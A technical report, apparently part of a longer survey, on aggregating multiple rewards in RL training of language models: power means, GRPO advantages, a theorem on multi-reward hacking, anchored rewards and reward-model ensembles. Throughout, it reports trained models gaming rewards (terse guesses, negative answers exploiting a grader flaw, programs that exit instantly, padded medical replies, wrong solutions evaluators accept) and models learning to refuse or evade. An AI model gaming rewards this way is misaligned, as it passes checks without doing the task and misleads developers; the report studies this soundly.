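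The sum doesn't rank such answers first, since a correct answer with the same format and length scores 3 instead of 2. But they are easier to produce, and the training method makes them hard to abandon. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives response $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Once nearly every response in a group is short, well formatted and wrong, there is seldom a correct one to reinforce.

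Training lowered the model's average accuracy on three maths benchmarks from 56% to 38%. But a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, improved from 8% to 16% when trained on the same sum. Equal weights also did almost as well as the best alternative (78.9 against 79.5 out of 100) when the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together.

### Weights that follow the scores

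Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to recalculate the weights during training. If reward $i$ has a running mean $\mu_i$, a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and a recent change $\Delta_i$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the running means, its weight is proportional to

$$\log\!\left(1+e^{5(\bar\mu-\mu_i)}\right)\times\left(1+\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\right)\times\log\!\left(1+e^{-5\Delta_i}\right).$$

The three factors give more weight to rewards that are behind the others, unstable, or no longer improving. Suppose each response scores 0 or 1 on accuracy, format and length. If accuracy averages 0.3, the other two average 0.95 each, and none of the averages is changing, accuracy gets a weight of 2.67 and the others get 0.17 each, a ratio of 16 to 1. A power mean of the three averages would produce the same ratio at an α of about 2.4.

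With these adaptive weights, the model reached 61% accuracy and a format score of 70%, compared with a format score of 94% for the sum. Inequality aversion was only part of the reason, since accuracy was still 57% without the factor for rewards that are behind. An earlier method that gives more weight to low-scoring rewards reached 44% accuracy, and fixed weights that counted accuracy twice as much as each other reward reached 46%.

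### A theorem about treating rewards alike

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a class of aggregation rules can drive training towards the easier reward. Its model has a main reward, such as correctness, and a secondary one, such as brevity, each either 0 or 1. For a given prompt, the policy can guess quickly, work the problem out, or do something useless. The table shows the probability of each result.

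| | Right and short | Short only | Right only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Work it out | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |
| Useless response | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here η is the chance of achieving both goals at once, and ρ measures how often working the problem out succeeds otherwise. Both are below 1, and neither is related to the inequality-aversion symbols in the earlier table.

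The theorem covers any rule $f$ that is symmetric, so that swapping the two rewards changes nothing, and never falls when a reward rises. The rule must also score achieving one goal above achieving neither, so that $f(0,1)>f(0,0)$. For any such rule, GRPO ends up guessing every time, whatever the policy's initial probabilities. Li and colleagues prove this for a version of GRPO without sampling noise, in which each update equals its average.

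The proof starts by comparing the expected rewards. Guessing and working it out are equally likely to be both right and short, so those cases cancel. In the remaining cases, guessing always earns $f(0,1)$. Working it out earns $f(1,0)$, which is the same amount by symmetry, but only with probability ρ. Therefore

$$\mathbb E_{\text{guess}}[f]-\mathbb E_{\text{work}}[f]=(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\bigl(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\bigr)>0.$$

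In the rest of the proof, a guess has a higher average advantage than a worked solution throughout training, because a response's GRPO advantage never falls when its own reward rises. Worked solutions can still become more common at first, because they score higher than useless responses. But advantages average to zero over the policy's responses, so once useless responses have almost disappeared, guesses must have a positive average advantage and worked solutions a negative one. Guesses then replace worked solutions.

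With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, working the problem out gives the right answer 91% of the time, and guessing gives it 10% of the time. But the two rewards add up to an average of 1.10 for guessing and 1.01 for working it out. Li and colleagues calculate that a policy that at first works the problem out 45% of the time and guesses 5% of the time still ends up guessing.

The optimiser has made no mistake here, because guessing really does have the higher expected reward. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wanted. If correctness is worth $w_P$ to the developer and brevity $w_A$, working it out is better by

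$$(1-\eta)(\rho\,w_P-w_A).$$

So hacking occurs when $\rho\,w_P>w_A$. A developer who valued both rewards equally would not object to the guessing. The model also omits any way for answers to become both right and short more often, which a developer using these rewards would hope for.

### What α changes when scores are 0 or 1

The power mean is symmetric, so the theorem applies to it whenever achieving one goal alone earns something. With two scores of 0 and 1,

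$$W_\alpha(0,1)=2^{-1/(1-\alpha)}\quad\text{for }\alpha<1,\qquad W_\alpha(0,1)=0\quad\text{for }\alpha\ge1.$$

This is 0.5 at α = 0, 0.25 at α = 0.5 and about 0.001 at α = 0.9. The theorem's condition holds if and only if α is below 1.

Raising α towards 1 helps less than it appears to from these numbers. In a group where no response achieves both goals, rewards take only two values, 0 and $W_\alpha(0,1)$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantages are the same whether the higher value is 0.5 or 0.001. If two responses out of eight are short and wrong and the other six are long and wrong, the short ones get an advantage of 1.73 in either case. In the additive version of the formula, α makes no difference below 1, because raising 0 or 1 to the power 1 − α leaves it unchanged.

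When each score is 0 or 1, any α of 1 or more gives a combined score of 1 if both goals are met and 0 otherwise. The geometric mean, the power mean at α = 2 and the minimum are therefore the same rule. In Li and colleagues' model, guessing and working out the answer both earn 1 with probability η, so this rule can't distinguish them. Whichever is more common at the start takes over, unless η is 0, in which case no response earns a reward and the policy learns nothing.

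So an α of 1 or more removes the pressure towards guessing without adding any pressure towards solving the problem.

### The minimum in practice

Li and colleagues tested several rules on hard maths problems, with Qwen models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In one test, the secondary reward was for using fewer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). In the other, it was for giving a negative number as the final answer, which imitates a flaw in a grading program. The table shows pass@4, the probability that at least one of four attempts is right.

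| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × secondary | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Standardise each reward, then add | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
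| Secondary reward only if correct | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

The sum failed in all four tests. Asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, the smaller model trained for correctness and brevity replied with a boxed 1 and no working. The answer is 4. (The untrained models' scores are probably too low, since their answers averaged almost 500 tokens and the limit was 512.)

The minimum did no better on brevity. It gives no credit for a short wrong answer, but short guesses are sometimes right and then earn the full joint reward. The 1.7B model trained on the minimum averaged 9 tokens per response and was right 12.5% of the time. The model trained on correctness alone usually reasoned at length, so it was both right and short only 4.3% of the time. Guessing therefore scored higher under the minimum.

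Training on the minimum was far from the best strategy, though. Models trained this way were both right and short 12.5% of the time at 1.7B and 20.5% at 4B, compared with 16.4% and 33.2% for models trained to earn the secondary reward only when correct. The minimum rewards being both right and short, so training on it did worse even by its own standard, probably because the reward is so rare at first. The untrained 1.7B model was right and short in 0.6% of its responses, so at most about 5% of groups of eight would contain a rewarded response. A long correct solution earns nothing under the minimum, so nothing in training preserves the reasoning that the model might later have shortened.

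The negative-answer test shows another weakness. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. On the others, every response has a minimum of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. Training therefore doesn't penalize negative answers on these problems, and it sometimes rewards them on the other 5%. The 4B model learned to give negative answers 76% of the time. The 1.7B model did not learn to do this, but it still scored well below the model trained on correctness alone.

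The researchers also trained two Llama models on problems the models could already solve about half the time. With the negative-answer reward, the minimum cut pass@4 from 0.811 to 0.083 for the smaller model and from 0.873 to 0.235 for the larger one. With a brevity reward, both models avoided collapse by fitting their reasoning into the 128 tokens allowed. Their accuracy was 0.55 to 0.62, compared with 0.77 after training on correctness alone. Across the two model families, the minimum led to collapse in five of eight tests. The researchers did not run the geometric mean separately, but with 0/1 scores it would have given the same rewards as the minimum.

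### Smaller weights and standardised rewards

Giving the secondary reward a weight of 0.1 prevented collapse in only one of the four Qwen tests. This is again partly because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group. When every answer in the group is wrong, rewards of 0 and 0.1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. A small weight therefore protects the main reward only on prompts that the model already solves some of the time. In the negative-answer test with the 1.7B model, lower weights only delayed the collapse.

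Standardising each reward separately within the group, as GDPO and a similar method, MO-GRPO, do, stops a reward with a large spread from dominating the sum, but it doesn't make the more important reward count for more. If every response in a group is wrong, correctness has no spread to standardise, and brevity is the only reward left. The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, and in Li and colleagues' calculations, a policy that mostly works problems out can survive under MO-GRPO if η is high enough. In their Qwen maths experiments, however, MO-GRPO collapsed every time. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, GDPO with equal weights reached 53% accuracy, above the plain sum's 38% but below the untrained model's 56%.

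Li and colleagues also found that a collapse is hard to reverse. They gave the secondary reward a weight that rose while fewer than half of the responses earned that reward and fell when more did. Once the 1.7B model had learned to write short answers, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The model was still giving 9-token guesses at the end of training, with a pass@4 of 0.140.

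Collapse can also happen late in training. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the sum of correctness and the negative-answer reward matched the correctness-only model for most of training. Its accuracy then fell to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for the correctness-only model.

### Crediting secondary rewards only when the main one is met

Li and colleagues' own remedy is to treat one reward as an anchor and ignore the others unless a response earns it. With correctness $R_P$ as the anchor and a secondary reward $R_A$, the combined reward is

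$$R=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}.$$

At λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. For 0/1 scores, this reward is halfway between rewarding correctness alone and rewarding the minimum. The reward is not symmetric, so the theorem doesn't apply. In the same model of training, the expected reward for working the problem out is now higher by $(1-\eta)\rho/(1+\lambda)$, and Li and colleagues prove that working it out takes over whenever ρ is above 0.

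In the brevity tests, the anchored models kept most of the accuracy gained from training on correctness alone, with pass@4 of 0.453 against 0.481 for the smaller model and 0.581 against 0.634 for the larger. Their answers were 33% and 44% shorter. Performance didn't depend much on λ. As λ rose from 0.25 to 4, the smaller model's accuracy on single attempts stayed between 0.25 and 0.28, compared with 0.31 for correctness alone. In the programming tests, the secondary reward was for programs that finish almost instantly. When trained on the sum, the smaller model learned to write programs that exit at once, and its pass@4 fell to 0.000. The anchored model scored 0.335, slightly above the 0.325 from training on correctness alone.

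The anchor didn't eliminate short wrong answers. They made up 39% of the smaller model's responses in the brevity test, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone. A wrong answer gets no reward at any length, so the rule doesn't discourage guessing on problems the model can't solve.

The developer can choose the anchor directly or use a test proposed by Li and colleagues, which briefly trains a copy of the model on each reward alone and selects the reward that moves the copy least from its starting behaviour. The idea is that an easily exploited reward quickly produces responses that the original model would almost never have written. The test selected correctness in every setting they tried. But it measures how exploitable a reward is rather than how important it is, and a harmless reward for something trivial might also move the model very little.

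### When no objective comes first

Using correctness as the anchor makes sense when combining it with brevity, because a short wrong answer is worth little. An anchor makes much less sense when the scores represent different people's satisfaction. If Ann's score were the anchor, Bob's satisfaction would count only when Ann was already satisfied, and there is no reason to choose Ann if they are equal stakeholders. The symmetry in the theorem is the anonymity axiom, which is reasonable to require for people but not for qualities like correctness and brevity. Li and colleagues leave the case of several main objectives for future work.

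The theorem still matters for equal stakeholders. If $w_P=w_A$, the condition for hacking, $\rho\,w_P>w_A$, can't hold. The danger is instead that the policy serves whoever is easier to satisfy. Suppose Bob is satisfied whenever the policy "guesses", and Ann is harder to satisfy, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9 as before. Applying any power mean with α below 1 to each response then leads the policy to satisfy Bob every time and Ann 10% of the time.

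Combining each person's average over the whole policy avoids this. With the ex ante geometric mean, the best policy in this example chooses Ann's action about 49% of the time, which satisfies Ann 50% of the time and Bob 56%. The theorem doesn't apply because the reward for a response now depends on how well each person is doing under the current policy.

### Checklists with many criteria

Compensation becomes easier as the number of criteria grows. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies training on rubrics, which are checklists that a language model uses to judge an answer. The usual reward is a weighted sum of the criteria met. On medical questions, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward raised its rubric coverage (its score on criteria like those used in training) from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its appropriateness (its score on separate criteria written by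 physicians) from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model scored both. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a long text.

The researchers could see the incentive to hack the reward before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the summed reward changed. Mentioning a checklist item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. If two criteria have equal weight, a reminder to drink water adds as much reward as a correct decision about whether to call an ambulance, and the reminder is much easier to write.

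They then kept the criteria and changed how the reward combined them.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
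| One rewritten group for everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |

In an all-or-nothing group, meeting a criterion earns credit only if the policy meets all the others in the group too. Suppose a group has three criteria that the policy meets independently with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The chance of earning the group's credit is their product, 0.162. A small increase in the third probability raises this chance by 0.81 times the increase, while the same increase in either of the others raises it by only 0.18 times as much. Under a sum with equal weights, the same increase in any of the three would raise the expected reward equally.

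In medicine, grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that summing the scores caused part of the damage. In science, grouping the original criteria helped much less, and every trained model in the table remained well below the untrained one on appropriateness. The reward still sums the group scores, so a policy can gain by adding material that earns credit in another group.

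Putting everything in a single group is the closest equivalent of the minimum, and it did better here than the minimum did in Li and colleagues' tests, possibly because a lucky guess can produce a correct number but is unlikely to satisfy a whole medical checklist. However, it weakened the training signal, since about two thirds of the groups of sampled responses had identical rewards. Partial credit for each rewritten group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, with an appropriateness of 36.3, so the strictness of the rule was not the most important factor.

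### Smooth rules for graded scores

Many reward models give graded scores, and for these a developer can reduce compensation without an all-or-nothing rule. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed an early method that turns each reward into a win rate against a reference response and adds the logarithms:

$$u=\sum_i\log p_i,$$

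where $p_i$ is the win rate calculated from reward $r_i$.

They called this a log-sigmoid transformation and derived the logarithm from the KL penalty. With penalty $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$. If the developer wants that factor to be $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the probability that the response is better than the reference on every quality, then $u$ must be $\log p$. If the judgements on different qualities are independent, $p$ is the product of the win rates, and $\log p$ is the sum above.

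The rule ranks responses by the geometric mean of their win rates, which is α = 1 in this report's terms. Suppose one response has win rates of 0.9 on both qualities, and another has 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. Their raw Bradley–Terry rewards both sum to 4.39, but the products of their win rates are 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced response ranks clearly higher.

The weight on a small gain in $r_i$ is $1-p_i$, the chance of losing to the reference. For the unbalanced response, the weights are 0.55 on the weak quality and 0.01 on the strong one. The low weight on high scores also limits hacking of a single reward model, because the policy gains almost nothing by raising a score that is already high. With β = 1 and raw rewards, raising a win rate from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response ten times as likely relative to its original probability. With the transformed reward, the same change makes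 it about 1% more likely.

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless, and counted how often its responses beat the starting model's median on both qualities. They scored the responses with a larger reward model that they hadn't used for training. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, and the gap was largest when the policy had moved far from its starting point. It also did better when the policy had moved only a little and had few opportunities for hacking, so preventing compensation seems to have helped apart from any effect on hacking. In separate tests with one reward at a time, the transformation reduced two habits that raw rewards had encouraged, writing everything as a list and telling users to consult a professional.

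The choice of reference strongly affects the results. When Wang and colleagues trained on harmlessness alone, they used stock refusals as the reference. For helpfulness, they used high-scoring samples from the starting model. Using 0 as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than using raw rewards, as expected, since the zero of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary.

The method also needs graded scores. Any function applied separately to each 0/1 score can produce only two values, so adding the results is equivalent to another weighted sum. Li and colleagues confirmed this with GRPO, where the log-sigmoid method produced the same advantages as the sum and collapsed in the same Qwen tests.

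Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed the α formula itself. They named their transformation after the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe goods that are extremely valuable when scarce and worth little more when plentiful. For a reward $r$ with a threshold τ, it is

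$$
T(r)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\alpha}-1}{1-\alpha} & \text{if } r>\tau,\\[2mm] b\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau,\end{cases}
$$

with $\log(r-\tau+1)$ in the upper line when α = 1. Above the threshold, gains count for less and less. Below it, each point counts $b$ times as much as a point just above it. The lower line is straight, so negative scores cause no trouble, but a disastrous score gets no more weight per point than a slightly disappointing one. At α = 1 and $b$ = 2, a small gain counts 2 below the threshold and 0.25 at three points above it.

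The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on helpfulness plus a transformed harmlessness reward. A larger Gemma model compared the trained model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. The table gives the share of wins among comparisons that weren't ties, with the share of ties in brackets.

| α | $b$ | Wins on harmlessness | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
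| 1 | 2 | 75% (55% ties) | 52% (19% ties) |
| 1 | 1 | 88% (82% ties) | 7% (45% ties) |
| 0 | 2 | 65% (52% ties) | 60% (16% ties) |

Compared with the plain sum, the setting with α = 1 and $b$ = 2 made answers more harmless without making them less helpful. The plain sum had produced obvious reward hacking, such as adding a medical disclaimer to a reply about food and culture. But most of the improvement also appeared at α = 0, where the only change was a steeper penalty below the threshold. Raising α from 0 to 1 then made answers more harmless but somewhat less helpful.

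The result for α = 1 and $b$ = 1 is puzzling. This setting gives the model less incentive to be harmless than the plain sum does, because it only reduces the reward for high scores, yet the model became so evasive that it almost never won on helpfulness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed the evasiveness by reading the answers but didn't explain it. Differences between training runs could be part of the reason, so it is risky to infer a precise effect of α from these three rows.

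## Errors in the reward models and the cost of taking the minimum

A policy can exploit a sum of rewards even when every reward model is accurate. Real reward models also have errors, and α affects which errors matter most in training.

### What noise does to each average

Suppose each estimated score is the true score plus an error, $\hat u_i=u_i+e_i$, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The arithmetic mean of the estimated scores is then right on average. Positive and negative errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of its error is $\sigma/\sqrt n$ with n scores, or about 0.45σ with five.

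Errors don't cancel in the minimum. If the true scores are equal, the lowest estimate is the one with the most negative error. For two scores we can calculate the effect from

$$\min(\hat u_1,\hat u_2)=\frac{\hat u_1+\hat u_2}{2}-\frac{|\hat u_1-\hat u_2|}{2}.$$

The first term is right on average. The two estimates differ by an average of $2\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, or 1.13σ, so the minimum is too low by half of that, 0.56σ, on average. This shortfall grows to 0.85σ for three scores, 1.16σ for five and 1.54σ for ten. The minimum is also noisier than the mean, with a standard deviation of 0.67σ for five scores.

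The shortfall can change how responses rank because it is largest when the true scores are close together, so noise makes the minimum penalise equality. In the five-person example with σ = 0.1, any of Response C's five equal scores can come out lowest, and its estimated minimum averages 0.38 instead of 0.50. Response B's estimated minimum still averages about 0.40, because the minority member's score is almost always the lowest. B therefore comes out ahead on average, although C has the higher true minimum.

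The geometric mean has a different problem. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial W_1}{\partial u_i}=\frac{W_1}{n\,u_i},$$

which grows without limit as $u_i$ approaches 0. At Response A, a small error in the minority member's score of 0.10 changes the geometric mean by 1.16 times the error, compared with 0.13 times for an error in a majority member's score. If the reward model puts the minority member's score at 0.01, the geometric mean falls from 0.58 to 0.37. At 0.001 it is 0.23, and the derivative is 46. Few reward models can tell a score of 0.01 from one of 0.001.

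The combined score has this unlimited sensitivity near zero for every α above 0 and up to 1. For α above 1, the derivative can't exceed $n^{1/(\alpha-1)}$, which is 5 for five scores at α = 2. For the minimum, it can't exceed 1. So near zero, the geometric mean (α = 1) is much more sensitive to errors than the minimum.

Errors can also push an estimate below zero. With σ = 0.1, this happens to 16% of estimates when the true score is 0.10. The developer then has to replace the negative number with a small positive one, and choosing 0.001 instead of 0.01 has the effect just described.

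This assumes that errors are the same size at every score level. If errors are proportional to the scores, the geometric mean doesn't magnify errors in low scores. A 10% error in one of five scores changes the mean by about 2%, whether that score is high or low. Errors in win rates near zero are proportional in this way, because an error of ε in a Bradley–Terry reward changes the logarithm of the win rate by at most ε.

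### Several models for one quantity

When five reward models estimate the same quantity, a high α is meant to stop the policy from exploiting responses that one of them overrates. Suppose all five models give a good response a score of 1, while four give a nonsensical response 0.2 and the fifth gives it 5.5. The nonsensical response has a higher mean than the good one (1.26 versus 1) but a lower minimum (0.2 versus 1). Taking the minimum gives this protection as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response.

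Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean and the minimum with a third rule, which subtracts a multiple $c$ of the variance between the $k$ models:

$$\bar R-\frac{c}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i-\bar R)^2.$$

When the disagreements are small, this is close to the Kolm–Pollak rule with $\lambda = 2c$. But once one model's score is more than $1/(2c)$ above the average, raising it further lowers the total, which no welfare function should do. That makes sense if a lone high score is probably a mistake, but if the scores measured how pleased people were, the rule would penalise a response for pleasing someone even more.

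The researchers trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied the labels, a quarter of which the researchers flipped to imitate disagreement between annotators. They then picked the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. Under the mean, searching through more responses eventually lowered the larger model's scores for the chosen ones, but this didn't happen under the two cautious rules. In reinforcement learning, those two rules prevented the decline with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

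Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data at Google and got less encouraging results. Each model's Bradley–Terry scores contain an unknown constant, which they had to fix before taking a minimum. They did this by adding a penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. The rules for combining scores then performed similarly. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall, though slightly ahead in summarisation with the smaller reward models.

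How the models differed mattered more. With the largest reward models, summaries chosen by a single model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models that differed only in their fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five separately pretrained models raised it to 90%.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, found similar results when they reran the three rules with four reward models. On helpfulness comparisons, the mean agreed with the human choice 55.0% of the time, the minimum 54.8% and the variance penalty 54.6%, compared with 44.6% for a single model.

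Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) make the best theoretical case for the minimum in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Their method trains several policies directly on comparisons, each on a separate part of the data, and favours responses to which all of the policies assign high probability. In a simplified setting with finitely many prompts and responses, they prove that the method can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if the data cover other responses badly. However, each of the $L$ policies gets only $1/L$ of the data, and the bound on the squared error grows with $L^2$, so they recommend the smallest $L$ that makes the lowest estimate reliably pessimistic. Two or three policies were enough in most of their experiments, and adding more worsened the results for two of the language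 models.

### Errors that every model shares

Neither the mean nor the minimum helps when all the reward models overrate the same feature. About 8% of the responses in Eisenstein and colleagues' helpfulness data were lists, but after training on the average of five reward models, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length after training on one ensemble. After training on another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. The same changes appeared when the researchers trained on the individual models, so taking the minimum would have given little protection.

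Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much protection is left when errors are correlated. If $J$ models have errors with standard deviation σ and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

$$v=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

As $J$ grows, this approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ instead of 0. The table shows the same idea for the minimum, in multiples of $\sigma$, for five models with equally correlated normal errors.

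| Correlation | Mean: average error | Mean: standard deviation | Minimum: average error | Minimum: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | −1.16 | 0.67 |
| 0.39 | 0 | 0.72 | −0.91 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The middle row uses a correlation from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which measured it among nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. At that correlation, nine judges provide as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. On 5% of the items, all nine were wrong. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single judge. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%, and cleverer ways of combining the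 votes closed at most 11% of that gap.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Errors were more strongly correlated between two judges that differed only in training seed than between different models on average, but choosing judges from different families or giving them different prompts didn't eliminate the shared errors.

As Afrin and Shihab argue, a developer can't detect an error that all the models share by looking at their scores. Let $q$ be a response's true quality and $q+e_j$ its score from model $j$. If the true quality were $q+h$ and every model's error were $e_j-h$, the scores would be the same, so no function of them can distinguish the two cases, whatever α is. Disagreement between models reveals only the part of the error that they don't share.

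The shared part of the error can do more harm when a developer chooses from more responses. Afrin and Shihab show that if a developer picks the highest-scoring of $K$ responses, the score overstates that response's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, apart from any constant that affects all responses to the prompt equally. This bound is 2.6 times the standard deviation of the combined error for 32 responses and 4.3 times for 12,500.

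They also compared rules on grade-school maths problems, using five judges to choose among 32 attempts at each problem. At least one attempt was right for 44 of the 120 test problems. Using the mean gave right answers to 12 problems, while the minimum, a variance penalty and weights based on the errors' covariance each gave 13. The best single judge chose right answers to 9. These differences are too small to rank the ensemble rules, but the experiment gives no sign that the minimum is much better than the mean.

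The failure can be much more severe in reinforcement learning. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same kind of maths problem without giving it the answers. Four language models, including the one in training, read each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct. The reward was the average of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it ranked solutions by the geometric mean of the probabilities (α = 1). Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted. The researchers didn't try the minimum, which might have delayed the collapse if one evaluator had kept giving these solutions low probabilities. In the single-evaluator case, showing the evaluator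 the correct answer on just 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

Shared errors can also make scores too low. In the experiments in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), when several judges shared a doubt, the model they trained learned to refuse, and combining the judges into a jury didn't remove the refusal. If the scores are combined by taking the minimum, one judge's doubt could be enough to cause a refusal.

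### A low score from a badly trained reward model

With one reward model per group, a low score can mean that the policy serves the group badly or that the group's reward model is inaccurate. An inaccurate model is most likely for groups that supplied little data. For two evenly matched responses, the standard error of the estimated Bradley–Terry gap after $m$ comparisons is about $2/\sqrt m$, which is 0.02 for a group with 10,000 comparisons and 0.4 for one with 25. With very few comparisons, the estimated gap can even be infinite, because this is the best fit whenever one response wins every comparison. If a group really prefers one response 73% of the time, that response has a one in five chance of winning all of five comparisons.

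Suppose Response D is better than Response E for both groups, but the minority's reward model underrates D.

| | Response D | Response E |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, true and estimated | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Minority, true | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Minority, estimated | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic mean of estimates | **0.60** | 0.55 |
| Geometric mean of estimates | **0.57** | 0.55 |
| Minimum of estimates | 0.40 | **0.50** |

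Taking the minimum trains the policy to give E, which is worse for everyone, including the minority it was supposed to protect. Any α above about 1.6 has the same result. Taking the mean can also lead to this kind of mistake, but the error would have to be larger, since the majority's accurate score still counts.

The minimum also discards information that could help the worst-off group. Imagine 16 drafts that vary in some quality both groups value equally, such as accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The majority's reward model has errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the minority's has errors of 0.15 and always gives the lower score. The draft with the highest minimum is then on average 0.10 better for the minority than a randomly chosen draft, whereas the draft with the highest mean is 0.14 better. The majority's model is the more accurate guide to what both groups want,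 and the minimum ignores it. (If the groups wanted opposite things, the majority's scores would be no help to the minority, and the mean could easily choose a draft the minority disliked.)

Training adds to the problem. When the lowest score gets most of the weight, raising that score increases the combined reward most, whether the response improves or the reward model makes a mistake. If the lowest score comes from the group with the least data, a high α focuses optimization on the reward model that is easiest to exploit.

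### A separate margin for uncertainty

A developer can deal with uncertainty by subtracting a margin from each party's score before combining the scores. Zhong and colleagues do this when they score each policy by the least favourable rewards consistent with the data. They assume that a party's reward is a weighted sum of known features $\phi$ of a response. Leaving aside a limit they put on the size of the weights, party $m$'s cautious value for a policy π is

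$$\underline V_m(\pi)=\hat V_m(\pi)-\Gamma\,\bigl\|\Sigma_m^{-1/2}\,\mathbb E_x[\phi(x,\pi(x))]\bigr\|.$$

Here $\hat V_m$ is the estimated average reward, $\Sigma_m$ measures how much the responses in the party's comparisons differed in each feature, and Γ shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The margin is therefore large for policies whose responses have features that varied little in the party's comparisons.

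Raising α can't replace this margin. In the next example the minority's reward model has seen few responses like F and many like G.

| | Response F | Response G |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, estimate and margin | 0.70 ± 0.02 | 0.60 ± 0.02 |
| Minority, estimate and margin | 0.60 ± 0.30 | 0.50 ± 0.05 |
| Mean of estimates | **0.650** | 0.550 |
| Minimum of estimates | **0.60** | 0.50 |
| Mean after subtracting margins | 0.490 | **0.515** |
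| Minimum after subtracting margins | 0.30 | **0.45** |

F has the higher estimate for both groups, so it is chosen at every α. A developer worried that F's 0.60 is a fluke can't address that by adjusting α, but after subtracting the margins, G is chosen even under the arithmetic mean. If the minority then supplies a hundred times as many comparisons and the estimates stay the same, its margins shrink to about a tenth of their size and F is chosen again.

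If a developer instead raises α from 1 to 5 because the reward models are noisy, the policy will also sacrifice much more of the majority's satisfaction for the minority's when the scores are accurate. The developer should lower α again once better reward models are available, but by then nobody may remember what value was chosen for fairness alone.

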